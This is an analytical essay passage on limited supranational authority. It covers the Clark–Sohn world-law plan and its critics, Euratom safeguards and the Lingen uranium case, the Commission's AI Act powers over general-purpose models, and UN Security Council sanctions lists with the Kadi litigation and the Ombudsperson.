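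Under the Clark–Sohn plan, a dictator who kept no forbidden weapons and threatened no neighbour could treat his own people as he liked, and no foreign army could help them. The Chicago draft would in principle allow the world government to help them, but a bad majority in that government could also interfere with wages, land and prices everywhere. Baratta writes that people saw the Clark–Sohn plan as the practical one, because it offered states something they all wanted and otherwise let them compete.

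### What critics said, and how Clark and Sohn answered

Reviewers doubted that governments would accept even the narrow version. The Spectator's *Peace Through Law* (1958) pointed out that a conference in Geneva had just failed to agree on fisheries and territorial waters, and that two-thirds of the world's people were "busy asserting their sovereignty, not surrendering it". Dozens of colonies were about to become independent, and their leaders were unlikely to want to give up armies they had just acquired.

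Clark and Sohn argued that nations already accepted many treaties that limited their control over domestic affairs. Lehman (1958), in *World Peace Through World Law*, replied that a nation under an ordinary treaty remains free to accept or reject its obligations according to its interests, whereas complete submission on arms would destroy the state itself. He also thought they had cause and effect backwards, because nations disarm when they stop fearing each other. Lehman was right that a promise to disarm for good differs from an ordinary treaty. His second point is less convincing, because a secret arms build-up can cause fear as well as result from it, and inspection can reduce that fear.

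Bingham compared the critics to the American colonies that hesitated to ratify the Constitution for fear of losing their sovereignty. But those colonies had just fought a war on the same side, while the United States and the Soviet Union were preparing to fight each other.

Getting Soviet consent was the largest practical obstacle. The Soviet jurist Kozhevnikov had written in 1948 that his country recognized the institutions of international law that could help it in its tasks and rejected those that conflicted with its purposes. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have exchanged its veto for 30 of 568 seats. Clark and Sohn replied that every government had an interest in avoiding nuclear war, and that a plan fair to all sides could appeal to that interest. Their new Charter would also take effect only if all of the most populous nations ratified it. The Soviet Union could therefore have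 refused at the start but never afterwards, which made the bargain more honest but probably harder to accept.

Both Indians and Americans could object to the population formula. India would have no more seats than the United States, despite having more than twice as many people, and Americans would pay far more than India for the same vote. Clark and Sohn considered other factors but rejected them as too complicated and likely to involve "uncertain and invidious distinctions". *World Parliamentary Assembly* quotes them as holding "no dogmatic views on this difficult subject", as long as some radical but equitable change gave the Assembly a fair basis for its limited powers. That flexibility was reasonable in a proposal, but governments would have had to agree on actual numbers.

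The plan's closed list of powers could also be amended. Baratta, who admires the plan, notes that Clark and Sohn made the Charter easier to amend "so that its powers could grow". They replied to anyone who feared this that nations would still have to ratify each amendment. That protects against a sudden seizure of power by the Assembly, but if enough other countries ratified an amendment, a country in the minority could be bound by powers it had voted against, with no right to leave.

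The harshest criticism concerned the peace force. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), an article from a study for the American government's disarmament agency, complained that the rules on bases and command would make the world's strongest regions militarily insignificant and its weakest ones important, with no evidence that this could work. Sohn had proposed a committee of five or seven commanders, preferably all from small nations, to keep a military hero from taking over. The article objected that he cited no experience of command by committee and gave no reason to expect small nations to have the necessary talent. It also drew on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that such a force would need a strategy, and that deciding on it would become a central concern of world politics.

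Schelling's point matters most because it applies to any force strong enough to do its job. The 3 percent rule makes it hard for one nation to take over the army through its ranks, but it doesn't stop a majority from taking control of the Assembly and giving the army lawful orders.

### The McCloy–Zorin principles of 1961

For a short time the two superpowers seemed to be moving toward agreement on disarmament. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed "general and complete disarmament" to the United Nations, under which nations would keep only the forces they needed for order at home. In September 1961 the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin agreed on a joint statement of principles for the negotiations.

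Baratta credits *World Peace through World Law* with contributing substantially to this movement, and several of the principles resemble it. Nations would eliminate their forces, bases and stockpiles in stages, each of them verified. An international disarmament organization would inspect them, with no veto over its inspections, and a UN peace force and reliable procedures for settling disputes would replace national armies. But McCloy and Zorin left out the courts for individuals, and their system would have regulated states instead.

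The agreement was a list of principles for a treaty that nobody had written, not the complete plan Baratta calls it, and the two sides had already failed to agree on an essential point. The Americans wanted inspectors to check the weapons each country still had as well as those it destroyed. The Soviet government regarded this as spying and refused, so McCloy dropped the clause from the statement and recorded his disagreement in a letter to Zorin. Without such a check, inspectors could watch a country destroy a hundred bombers without knowing how many it had left.

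In 1962 the United States presented an outline treaty to an 18-nation conference in Geneva. It tried to resolve the dispute over inspection by tying the amount of inspection at each step to how much disarmament was taking place and how dangerous a violation would be. The peace force would grow as national forces shrank, until no nation could threaten anyone beyond its borders. The conference never agreed on a treaty of this kind. According to Baratta, people stopped thinking about the idea because of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War, though the dispute over inspection was older than all of these.

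After the negotiations ended, the phrase reappeared in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose parties promised to pursue negotiations on general and complete disarmament. TRANSCEND Media Service's *A Proposal to Revive the 1961 Mccloy-Zorin Plan* (2025) argues for taking up the principles again, partly because Germany's constitution allows the country to transfer sovereign powers to international bodies.

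### The 2020 revival

Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff updated the Clark–Sohn plan in a 2020 book on reforming the United Nations. They kept the elected Assembly, the Executive Council without a veto, the volunteer army and the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court. Their largest changes concern votes, soldiers and the list of subjects.

Their voting formula counts wealth, which Clark and Sohn had excluded. A country's share of the votes is the average of its share of world population, its share of world output, and the 0.518 percent (1/193) that every member gets. India gets (17.885 + 5.404 + 0.518) / 3, or 7.94 percent, and Lesotho gets (0.030 + 0.004 + 0.518) / 3, or 0.18 percent. The table compares this formula with the present rule and with an updated version of Clark and Sohn's formula.

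| Country | Share of world population | Votes now | Clark–Sohn formula, updated | 2020 formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 17.9% | 0.52% | 5.28% | 7.94% |
| United States | 4.4% | 0.52% | 5.28% | 8.28% |
| Lesotho | 0.03% | 0.52% | 0.26% | 0.18% |

The new formula gives more votes to both large countries and fewer to the small one. It might help persuade the US government, but an American would have about four times the voting weight of an Indian, mostly because Americans are richer. The three authors acknowledge that many people would find this unjust and describe the formula as transitional.

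Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose a standing peace force of 600,000 to 1.2 million and a reserve of up to 2.4 million, which doubles the upper limits in the Clark–Sohn plan. They also raise the maximum share for one nation from 3 to 5 percent. They estimate that 800,000 soldiers would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 for each person on earth, compared with $234 under the present system of national armies. The saving depends on the national armies actually disappearing. The Assembly could exceed both limits on troop numbers if it declared an extreme emergency, and it would decide what counted as one.

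The new force would be weaker in one respect, because it could never have nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, whereas Clark and Sohn had kept a nuclear reserve. This removes the most frightening thing a captured authority could do. But a state with a few hidden warheads might then defy the only army in the world, so the arrangement would depend even more on inspectors finding such warheads in time.

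The revised Assembly could pass binding laws on the global environment as well as on peace. It would gain further powers in steps, which its members would review every five years. An earlier version, summarized in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, also expands the Assembly's jurisdiction gradually. Lopez-Claros and colleagues also want a Charter amendment that would let the UN use force to protect people from genocide and other mass atrocities inside their own countries. The UN could then act against a dictator who commits such crimes at home but stays at peace with other countries, whom the original plan would have left alone. This would bring the plan closer to the Chicago professors' idea of justice.

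Clark and Sohn's successors thus began adding to the list of powers before any government had adopted it. They had good reasons, since climate change and genocide are serious problems, but any authority with a short list of powers will regularly face similar reasons to add more.

Lopez-Claros and Dahl have since helped draft the Global Governance Forum's *Second UN Charter* (2026). Its companion volume, *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter*, proposes a parliamentary assembly, a UN budget based on a fixed proportion of national income, and a route to disarmament.

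## The European Commission's direct powers over nuclear material and AI models

The atomic authority proposed in 1946 and the Clark–Sohn plan never took effect, but the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, plays a similar role on a smaller scale. It has direct jurisdiction over companies in two fields, nuclear material and AI. It has sent its own inspectors into nuclear plants since 1960. Since 2 August 2026 it can also demand documents from the companies behind the most capable AI models, test those models, order them off the European market and fine the companies.

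The Commission has 27 members, one from each EU country, and a large permanent staff. It shares power with the Council, where national ministers vote, and with the European Parliament, which voters elect. The EU's Court of Justice can annul the acts of all three.

### Who owns the uranium and who counts it

The six states that founded Euratom wanted to build a nuclear industry during an energy shortage. Their treaty included safeguards, meaning the accounting and inspection of nuclear material, for two main reasons. The United States would export uranium only if buyers could trace it and kept it for civilian use, according to Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). People also saw the safeguards as a way to keep West Germany from building a bomb. Euratom now covers every EU country and uses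 the EU's institutions but remains a separate legal body.

Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its holder has declared. The article does not ban nuclear weapons, so France, which already has them, may make more. But a French company that has declared uranium as reactor fuel may not use it for something else without declaring the change.

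Most nuclear safeguards work is bookkeeping. Anyone who runs a nuclear installation must describe it to the Commission, keep records of the material and report changes. Inspectors compare these records with the material on site. They have access at all times to all the places, data and people that their task requires. At large plants they also install cameras and seals, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet*, and review the footage between visits. In the 1960s the system covered 29 mines and about 140 installations. It has since grown to about 700 installations and more than 1,500 small holders of nuclear material.

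Inspectors announce most of their visits, partly because diverting material from a power reactor is technically hard. Mildenstein reports 82 inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021 that were unannounced or had at most 48 hours' notice. That is more than one a week across the whole Community, though both were pandemic years and may not be typical. Software has since reduced the work. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that cut the number of video events needing close review from 700 in six months to 11.

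The inspectors mainly check what operators have declared. Mildenstein notes that they don't routinely sample the environment for traces of undeclared work, which could reveal a secret plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects many of the same sites and has more tools for detecting undeclared work. Euratom alone would therefore do much less than the drafters of 1946 wanted.

Euratom does share one of their boldest ideas, international ownership. Under Article 86, plutonium, enriched uranium and other special fissile materials belong to the Community. But Article 87 gives the companies and states that hold them an unlimited right of use, so the Community's ownership is mostly nominal, and the plants stay with their operators.

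The Commission can punish an operator that breaks the safeguards rules. Article 83 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) lists four sanctions in order of severity:

1. A warning.
2. The loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance.
3. Up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the member state choose together.
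4. The withdrawal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material.

The list does not include fines or prison sentences. The Commission has even less power over breaches of other parts of the treaty, because Article 145 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* requires it to ask the member state to impose a sanction.

Mildenstein lists eight sanction decisions, the latest from 2006. Seven were warnings, including one to a Spanish engineering school, and four of the eight decisions concerned British operators. The Commission has never used the fourth type of sanction she lists. There may be so few cases because operators obey the rules or because the Commission prefers to settle problems quietly.

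### The uranium that left Lingen by mistake

The Commission placed only one company under administration, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-western Germany and had about 200 employees. The company had unknowingly shipped about 147 kilograms of enriched uranium to the United States. *Commission Decision 90/413/Euratom* (1990) reconstructs the accident almost hour by hour.

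On 8 May 1990, workers left a pallet with three boxes of uranium outside, near the store for empty containers, and forgot about it. Three days later, another employee was preparing a shipment of empty containers. He saw labels warning of radioactive material but assumed the containers were empty because of where they stood, so he replaced the labels with ones marked "empty". A lorry took the containers to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane flew them to Seattle. On 15 May, the American parent company found the uranium in a routine radiation check. The German company told the Commission the next day.

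The Commission accepted that nobody had meant any harm, but still called the infringement serious, partly because someone "could very easily" enrich the uranium further until it had strategic value. This was exaggerated, because a thief would have needed an enrichment plant and far more uranium. By a rough calculation, the boxes held about 5 kilograms of uranium-235, while the International Atomic Energy Agency considers a bomb possible from 75 kilograms at this low level of enrichment. The better argument was that the company had lost track of nuclear material for a week and learned of the loss only from someone else.

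After a hearing in Brussels, the Commission decided on 1 August to put the company under administration for four months. The Commission and the German government jointly chose the administrators, who started on 21 August. They could see every document, enter every office and give managers and staff "any instructions whatsoever", but only on matters of safeguards, and the company kept running the rest of its business.

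Advanced Nuclear Fuels appealed on 6 October. Under Article 83, an appeal suspends the sanction unless the European Court of Justice orders otherwise, so the Commission asked for such an order. The company said it did not object to the administrators finishing their work. The Court granted the order on 7 December, two weeks before the four months were up (*Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*, 1990). A less cooperative company could have used the same rule to delay the administrators, perhaps for months.

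The Court gave its final judgment, in case C-308/90, in January 1993. According to a summary by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, it rejected all three of the company's arguments. One was that a simple mistake could not be a serious violation. The judges answered that Euratom could not do its job unless operators followed the accounting rules, so any disregard of them was serious. The company also pointed out that the infringement had ended before the Commission acted, but the Court found nothing in Article 83 that limited sanctions to continuing infringements.

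Third, the company argued that the sanction was disproportionate because it had already tightened its procedures and the Commission could have sent inspectors to check them. The Court replied that inspectors only verify the accounts, whereas an administrator can impose changes against the management's will. It added that the company's own improvements might not have satisfied the Commission without the sanction.

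This last reply seems a little generous to the Commission, since one could say the same of almost any company that corrects its own mistakes. The company got a hearing, a sanction with a narrow purpose and a judgment on each of its arguments. But the judgment came 25 months after the administrators had left, so even a victory would have been mostly symbolic. How well courts can restrain a world authority depends on their speed as well as their independence.

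### What the Commission can do to an AI company

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates many kinds of AI, mostly through national authorities. The main exception is general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The Commission supervises the providers of these models itself, through a department called the AI Office.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act as adopted in 2024 presumed this risk when a developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, and it let the Commission designate other similarly capable models. The risks the Act covers include making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop. Providers of such models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report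 serious incidents.

Suppose outside biologists find that a new model can help novices make a dangerous virus. The Commission can first demand the company's documents and test results under Article 91. If these aren't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

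The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The 3 percent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

Just before the deadline, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, but left the powers over general-purpose models unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that enforcement began on the original date and gives the new dates for the postponed rules.

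| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus, which also widens the AI Office's role |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate these providers, order corrections and impose fines |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
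| 2 December 2027 | Rules on high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules on high-risk systems inside regulated products |

For a year, the companies therefore had duties that the Commission could not enforce (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). When the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into sexual images made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, it had to use another law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Grok case is therefore weak evidence of how the Commission will treat a model that helps with weapons. Four months is also too short for a disputed fine to have gone through the courts.

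The AI Office may have too few staff to supervise general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. Testing whether a frontier model could help someone misuse pathogens takes rare expertise, and AI companies pay far more than the Commission. The American consultants of 1946 also worried about finding qualified atomic inspectors.

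The law itself also has two gaps. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has much less power over a dangerous model that a company is still developing. A recall also has little effect once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may already have a copy. Uranium is easier to control because it can't be copied, so once the Americans had found the boxes from Lingen, nobody else had them.

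### How the limits compare

| Limit | Euratom safeguards | AI Act, general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the powers come from | A treaty, which every member state must agree to amend | A statute, which Parliament and a large majority of states can amend |
| Defence | Exempts material in military processing or storage | Exempts AI systems solely for military, defence or national security use |
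| If the company refuses access | A judge decides within three days | No court order needed, but the company can go to court afterwards |
| Appeal against a penalty | Full review; the appeal suspends the sanction | Full review; the appeal does not suspend the fine automatically |
| Member states' say in appointments | Consulted on each new inspector; must agree on an administrator | No comparable say over AI Office staff |
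| Parliament | Consulted | Made the law jointly with the Council |

Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty limits the inspectors' powers to the purposes of the safeguards chapter, and the basic list of those powers has barely changed since 1957. The Council can adapt the procedures, but only unanimously. But in 2002 the Court of Justice held that Euratom also had some authority over the safety of nuclear installations, which the treaty doesn't mention as a separate subject, and EU legislation on reactor safety followed.

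The AI Office has grown faster, gaining new responsibilities under the AI Omnibus less than two years after the AI Act took effect. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office now has sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company made both. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that its new responsibilities also cover AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. This makes practical sense because one office can examine a model and the chatbot built on it together. It is still an early example of how easily a statutory authority can expand, although elected politicians chose to expand it and could reverse the decision.

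The exemption for defence is the clearest concession to state sovereignty. In 2005 the Commission suffered a rare defeat over it at the Court of Justice, in a case about Jason, a small reactor that the British Ministry of Defence had run at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. The Commission wanted data on the radioactive waste from dismantling the reactor. According to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law, the Court ruled that the Euratom Treaty does not cover military installations at all.

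States would probably have accepted neither regime without this exemption. It also means that Euratom's inspectors count the fuel of a university reactor but not the plutonium in French warheads. Euratom therefore protects better against a careless company or a thief than against government weapons, which were the main concern in 1946 and which it leaves to France, the only member that has them.

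An international judge rules on contested inspections, much as Clark and Sohn proposed for searches of undeclared sites. If an operator refuses to let an inspector in, the Commission must apply to the President of the Court of Justice, who has three days to decide. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission may issue the order itself but must submit it to the President without delay for approval. In either case, national authorities must ensure that the inspectors get access, so state officials would use any force needed.

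The AI Act has no such step for evaluations. The Commission can demand access to a model on its own authority, and a company that thinks the demand is unlawful has to challenge it in court or risk a fine. This difference can be defended on the grounds that testing a model through a programming interface is less intrusive than inspecting a factory. But source code is among an AI company's most valuable assets, and a leak of it from the AI Office could do more damage than any inspection at Lingen.

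In both regimes the Commission investigates the company, decides whether it broke the rules and chooses the penalty. Advanced Nuclear Fuels had its hearing in the Commission's offices. The separation of powers therefore begins only on appeal, when the Court of Justice can examine both the facts and the law and change the penalty. In the Kadi judgments, the Court showed its independence by annulling EU measures that implemented UN Security Council sanctions.

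Companies can also go to court when the Commission fails to act. Under the Euratom Treaty, a Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear fuel, and anyone affected by its decisions can refer them to the Commission, which has a month to respond. In case C-107/91, summarized by the legal database Lexploria, the Court ruled that the Commission had acted unlawfully by not answering such a complaint. A company that depends on a supranational body for its licence or fuel needs this protection at least as much as protection against fines.

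### Why it works in Europe

In the Lingen case, the German government helped choose the administrators, the company attended its hearing, and all parties expected one another to obey the judges. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) describes safeguards as an exclusive competence of the Community, but the treaty leaves the enforcement of sanctions to the member states. The Commission has no police, so if Germany had posted guards to keep the administrators out, the Commission could not have enforced the four months of administration.

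A member state that did this would have a lot to lose. It belongs to a common market and receives money from a common budget, and its own courts apply EU law every day. In October 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for keeping a disputed disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. The EU could enforce the penalty without an army only because it had money to withhold, whereas the UN has no budget on which a large power depends.

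A state can also leave Euratom, as Britain did when it left the EU in January 2020. After a transition period, Britain set up its own inspections under its national nuclear regulator. It did this carefully because its nuclear industry needed the trust of foreign suppliers. A government that left to hide something would not take the same care, and the Commission could do little about it except cut off trade.

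At first sight, the union matters less for AI than for nuclear material. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, but the Commission can regulate them without their governments' consent because they want to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people. A large enough market can therefore replace some of the authority that a federation would need. Other countries may also benefit if a company makes its model safer everywhere to satisfy Europe. But a company can instead keep its model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere, which leaves Europeans exposed to any weapon that is made with it and spreads.

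A world authority could copy some of the limits on the Commission more easily than its powers. It could have a short list of tasks, an exemption for ordinary defence work and a judge who rules on inspections within three days. Whether anyone obeyed that judge would depend on habits that European states took decades to acquire, even though the first six already had working courts and close trade with one another.

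### The democratic-deficit objection

Critics have complained for decades that the EU has a "democratic deficit", meaning that it takes important decisions that voters can't effectively change. National governments nominate the members of the Commission and Parliament approves them as a group, so a voter who dislikes what the Commission does has nobody obvious to vote out. The political scientists Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix have argued that voters never get to choose between rival leaders and programmes for Europe, because parties fight European elections mostly on national issues.

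Euratom is an extreme example because the Council only consults Parliament on Euratom matters, whereas Parliament helps write most EU laws. The current safeguards regulation required even less parliamentary involvement. According to the European Commission's *New Euratom Safeguards Regulation* (2025), the Council approved the draft in February 2025 and the Commission adopted it in May, with effect from 6 July. The real negotiation had taken place by June 2024, when, as Pacheco (2024) reported for Euronews, national ambassadors agreed on the changes behind closed doors. They mainly discussed the level of inspections, which determines how often officials may enter a company's premises. A parliament would normally debate this in public.

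Andrew Moravcsik, another political scientist, gave the best-known reply. He argues that the EU mostly does things that national democracies also hand to bodies voters don't directly control, such as central banks and technical regulators. Elected governments sit in the Council, the courts can intervene, and little can happen without large majorities. Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. Jacques Santer's Commission resigned in March 1999 over a mismanagement and favouritism scandal, when such a vote looked likely.

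The reply is fairly convincing for nuclear accounting. Few people have a political opinion about how a fuel factory should record its inventory, and the public would not want inspectors to go easier on a plant with ties to the governing party. The reply is weaker where the Commission decides what to permit. Taking a popular AI model off the market to prevent an attack that might never come could disrupt the work of millions of people, and experts have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept.

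Voters had a say in the AI rules through the European Parliament, which passed the AI Act in 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Parliament would have much less influence over a Commission decision about a particular model. The company concerned could ask the Court of Justice to overturn the decision, but Parliament could intervene only by amending the law or dismissing the entire Commission.

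## The UN Security Council's lists of individuals and its rules on weapons

The UN Security Council can order every country to freeze one person's bank account. It has done this to hundreds of people since 1999, mostly over suspected links to terrorism and without a trial. In 2004 it also ordered all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private individuals. States must obey because Article 25 of the UN Charter commits all members to carry out the Council's decisions.

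The Council has 15 members. The General Assembly elects ten of them for two-year terms. The other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a decision. Baruch tried to remove this veto for atomic violations in 1946.

### How a council for states came to act against people

The Charter's drafters were thinking mainly of wars between states. Under Article 39 the Council decides whether something threatens the peace, and under Article 41 it can then order measures short of force, such as a ban on trade. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. The sanctions lasted until 2003 and hurt ordinary Iraqis far more than Saddam Hussein's government. Streit had criticized League of Nations sanctions on much the same grounds.

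Diplomats therefore turned to sanctions against leaders. In 1994 the Council told states not to admit Haiti's military rulers and their families. In 1997 and 1998 it imposed a travel ban and an asset freeze on the leaders of UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola.

Resolution 1267 of October 1999 was still tied to a territory. The Taliban ruled most of Afghanistan and sheltered Osama bin Laden, whom the United States had charged over the 1998 bombings of two of its embassies. The Council froze the Taliban's money and restricted their flights, and said it would lift both measures once they handed him over. It added bin Laden and his associates to the freeze in December 2000. In January 2002, after the Taliban had lost power, the Council kept the sanctions but dropped the connection to Afghanistan. From then on, it could list a person living anywhere, for an unlimited time, even if no state had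 done anything wrong.

### From a proposal to a frozen account

Any UN member can propose a name to the sanctions committee, which has the same 15 members as the Council. The proposing government explains how the person is associated with Al-Qaida or, since 2015, with Islamic State, for example by raising money, recruiting or supplying arms. The committee decides by consensus, usually in writing, and the name goes on the list unless a member objects within ten working days. In the autumn of 2001, members had 48 hours to object.

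Any one of the 15 governments can therefore stop a listing, whereas in the Council itself only the permanent members have a veto. This protects people less than it seems to, because the members are diplomats who follow their governments' instructions, the proposing government may keep its evidence secret, and a government with no interest in the person has little reason to annoy an ally by objecting.

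In March 2026 the UN Security Council committee that oversees sanctions on ISIL and Al-Qaida added Abd El Hamid Salim Ibrahim Brukan Al-Khatouni to its list (*Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry*, 2026). Once a person is listed, banks must freeze their money and nobody may give them more, so even an employer who pays them wages may be committing a crime. Countries other than the person's own must refuse them entry, and nobody may supply them with arms. A government can release money for food, rent and medicine if it notifies the committee and the committee does not object.

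The Council calls these measures preventive, so it requires no criminal charge or conviction. That is reasonable for a freeze of a few weeks, which stops money from disappearing while the police investigate. But many people have stayed on the list for ten years or more, and to them the measures must seem little different from punishment.

The Council chooses the individuals and national authorities do all the enforcing, so the system falls between direct jurisdiction and state-mediated regulation. In some countries the list works almost like domestic law. When the committee amended it on 20 November 2026, the change took effect immediately in Canada, according to a government notice quoted in Mr. Sanctions' blog post *November 20, 2026* (2026). The European Union must first amend one of its own regulations, which gave listed people something they could challenge in court.

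### The Kadi case

On 17 October 2001, five weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman from Jeddah with investments and charitable work in several countries. The EU froze his assets within days. He denied supporting terrorism, but nobody showed him the evidence, and only a government could ask the committee to remove him from the list.

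Kadi sued in the EU's Court of First Instance in December 2001 and lost in September 2005. According to the European Court of Justice's later summary, the judges held that they had in principle no jurisdiction to review the EU's regulation, except under a few overriding rules of international law. Reviewing the regulation would in effect have meant reviewing the Security Council's decisions, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under other treaties.

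The European Court of Justice reversed this on 3 September 2008. In its *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Joined Cases C-402/05 P* (2008), it held that EU courts can review the EU's own measures even when these carry out a Security Council resolution. It also found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to an effective remedy in court, and to property. It had violated the first two because nobody had told him the reasons for the freeze. On property, Statewatch (2012) reports that the Court thought a freeze could sometimes be justified, but not when the owner had no chance to put his case to the authorities.

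The judgment annulled EU regulation 881/2002 only as far as it applied to Kadi and his fellow appellant, the Al Barakaat foundation. It did not annul the Security Council's resolution or remove anyone from the UN list. The Court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could supply its reasons, according to Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008). A law journal comment, *Terrorism and the ECJ* (2009), describes the Court as holding that Security Council resolutions bind only in international law and cannot override the EU's own standards of fundamental rights.

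The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and froze his assets again in November 2008. He sued again and won in September 2010. The Commission, the EU's Council of ministers and the United Kingdom appealed, and on 18 July 2013 the European Court of Justice ruled against them.

In its 2013 judgment, the Court held that an EU court must check that at least one of the stated reasons has a solid enough factual basis. The authorities may show secret evidence to the judges alone, but if they produce none, the judges can't simply trust the summary of reasons. The Court found one allegation, about firms in Albania, too vague to answer. The others were specific enough, but Kadi had disputed them in detail and the Commission had no evidence to support them, because the UN committee had never provided any. The Court therefore upheld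 the annulment of the 2008 regulation that had frozen his assets again.

By then the UN committee had removed Kadi from its list, in October 2012. Like the fuel company at Lingen, he received his final judgment after the sanction had ended, but his sanction had lasted eleven years, compared with four months for the company.

Other courts reached similar results. In January 2010 the British Supreme Court quashed the order that applied the list in the United Kingdom. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman who lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. Switzerland had confined him to the enclave for about six years by enforcing the travel ban, most of that time after Swiss prosecutors had dropped their investigation of him.

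A serious objection to these judgments is that the list will have gaps if each court can exempt people under its own standards. Financial sanctions work only if nearly every country applies them, since a financier needs only one safe place for an account. But the European judges had asked for little more than reasons, evidence and a hearing, and the Council could have avoided the conflict by offering these itself.

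### The Ombudsperson

In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the Al-Qaida list. The first was Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge. At first she could only report her findings to the committee, where any member could still keep a person on the list. In June 2011 the Council told her to make recommendations and made them harder for the committee to reject.

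The case of Lionel Dumont, in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur soumis en application de la résolution 2734* (2025), illustrates how the process works:

1. The committee received his petition on 28 December 2023, and the Ombudsperson spent six months asking governments for information.
2. In the next four months, the Ombudsperson completed the phase of dialogue with the petitioner's side and wrote a report for the committee.
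3. He presented the report to the committee on 23 December 2024.
4. Dumont came off the list on 21 February 2025 and received a redacted copy of the report in March.

The Ombudsperson assesses whether the listing has a reasonable and credible basis today. If he thinks it does, the name stays. If he recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering his report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. A member who disagrees can also refer the case to the full Council, where the permanent members have vetoes, but no member did this in at least the first ten years. Before 2011 one government could keep a person on the list indefinitely by refusing its consent, which is no longer possible in the committee.

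By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions. The committee had decided 105 of them after a full review and granted 72 (69 percent), removing 67 people and 28 companies or other organizations from the list. It removed another name through the same process in June, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

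The committee rarely removed anyone on request before an outsider looked at the evidence, and the figures suggest that governments had been keeping many people on the list without a good current reason. The success rate doesn't mean that two-thirds of the list is wrong, though, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to apply, and someone who did help Al-Qaida can be removed after breaking with it.

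The Ombudsperson's position is less secure than a judge's. The UN secretary-general appoints the Ombudsperson after consulting the sanctions committee, as Malay Mail (2022) reported when Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, got the post. Malanjum worked on a consultant's contract that depended on the UN's budget. He once had to cancel interviews with a petitioner and a character witness because there was no money for the trip, though he made the trip later. He also reported that slow translation was delaying decisions. He announced his resignation in March 2025, and The Sun's *Cameroonian born, Vera Ngassa appointed UNSC Ombudsperson* reports the appointment of another judge.

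Governments decide how much evidence to share, and the full reports remain confidential. The European Court of Justice said in 2013 that the UN's procedure, even with the improvements, did not guarantee effective judicial protection.

### The lists without an Ombudsperson

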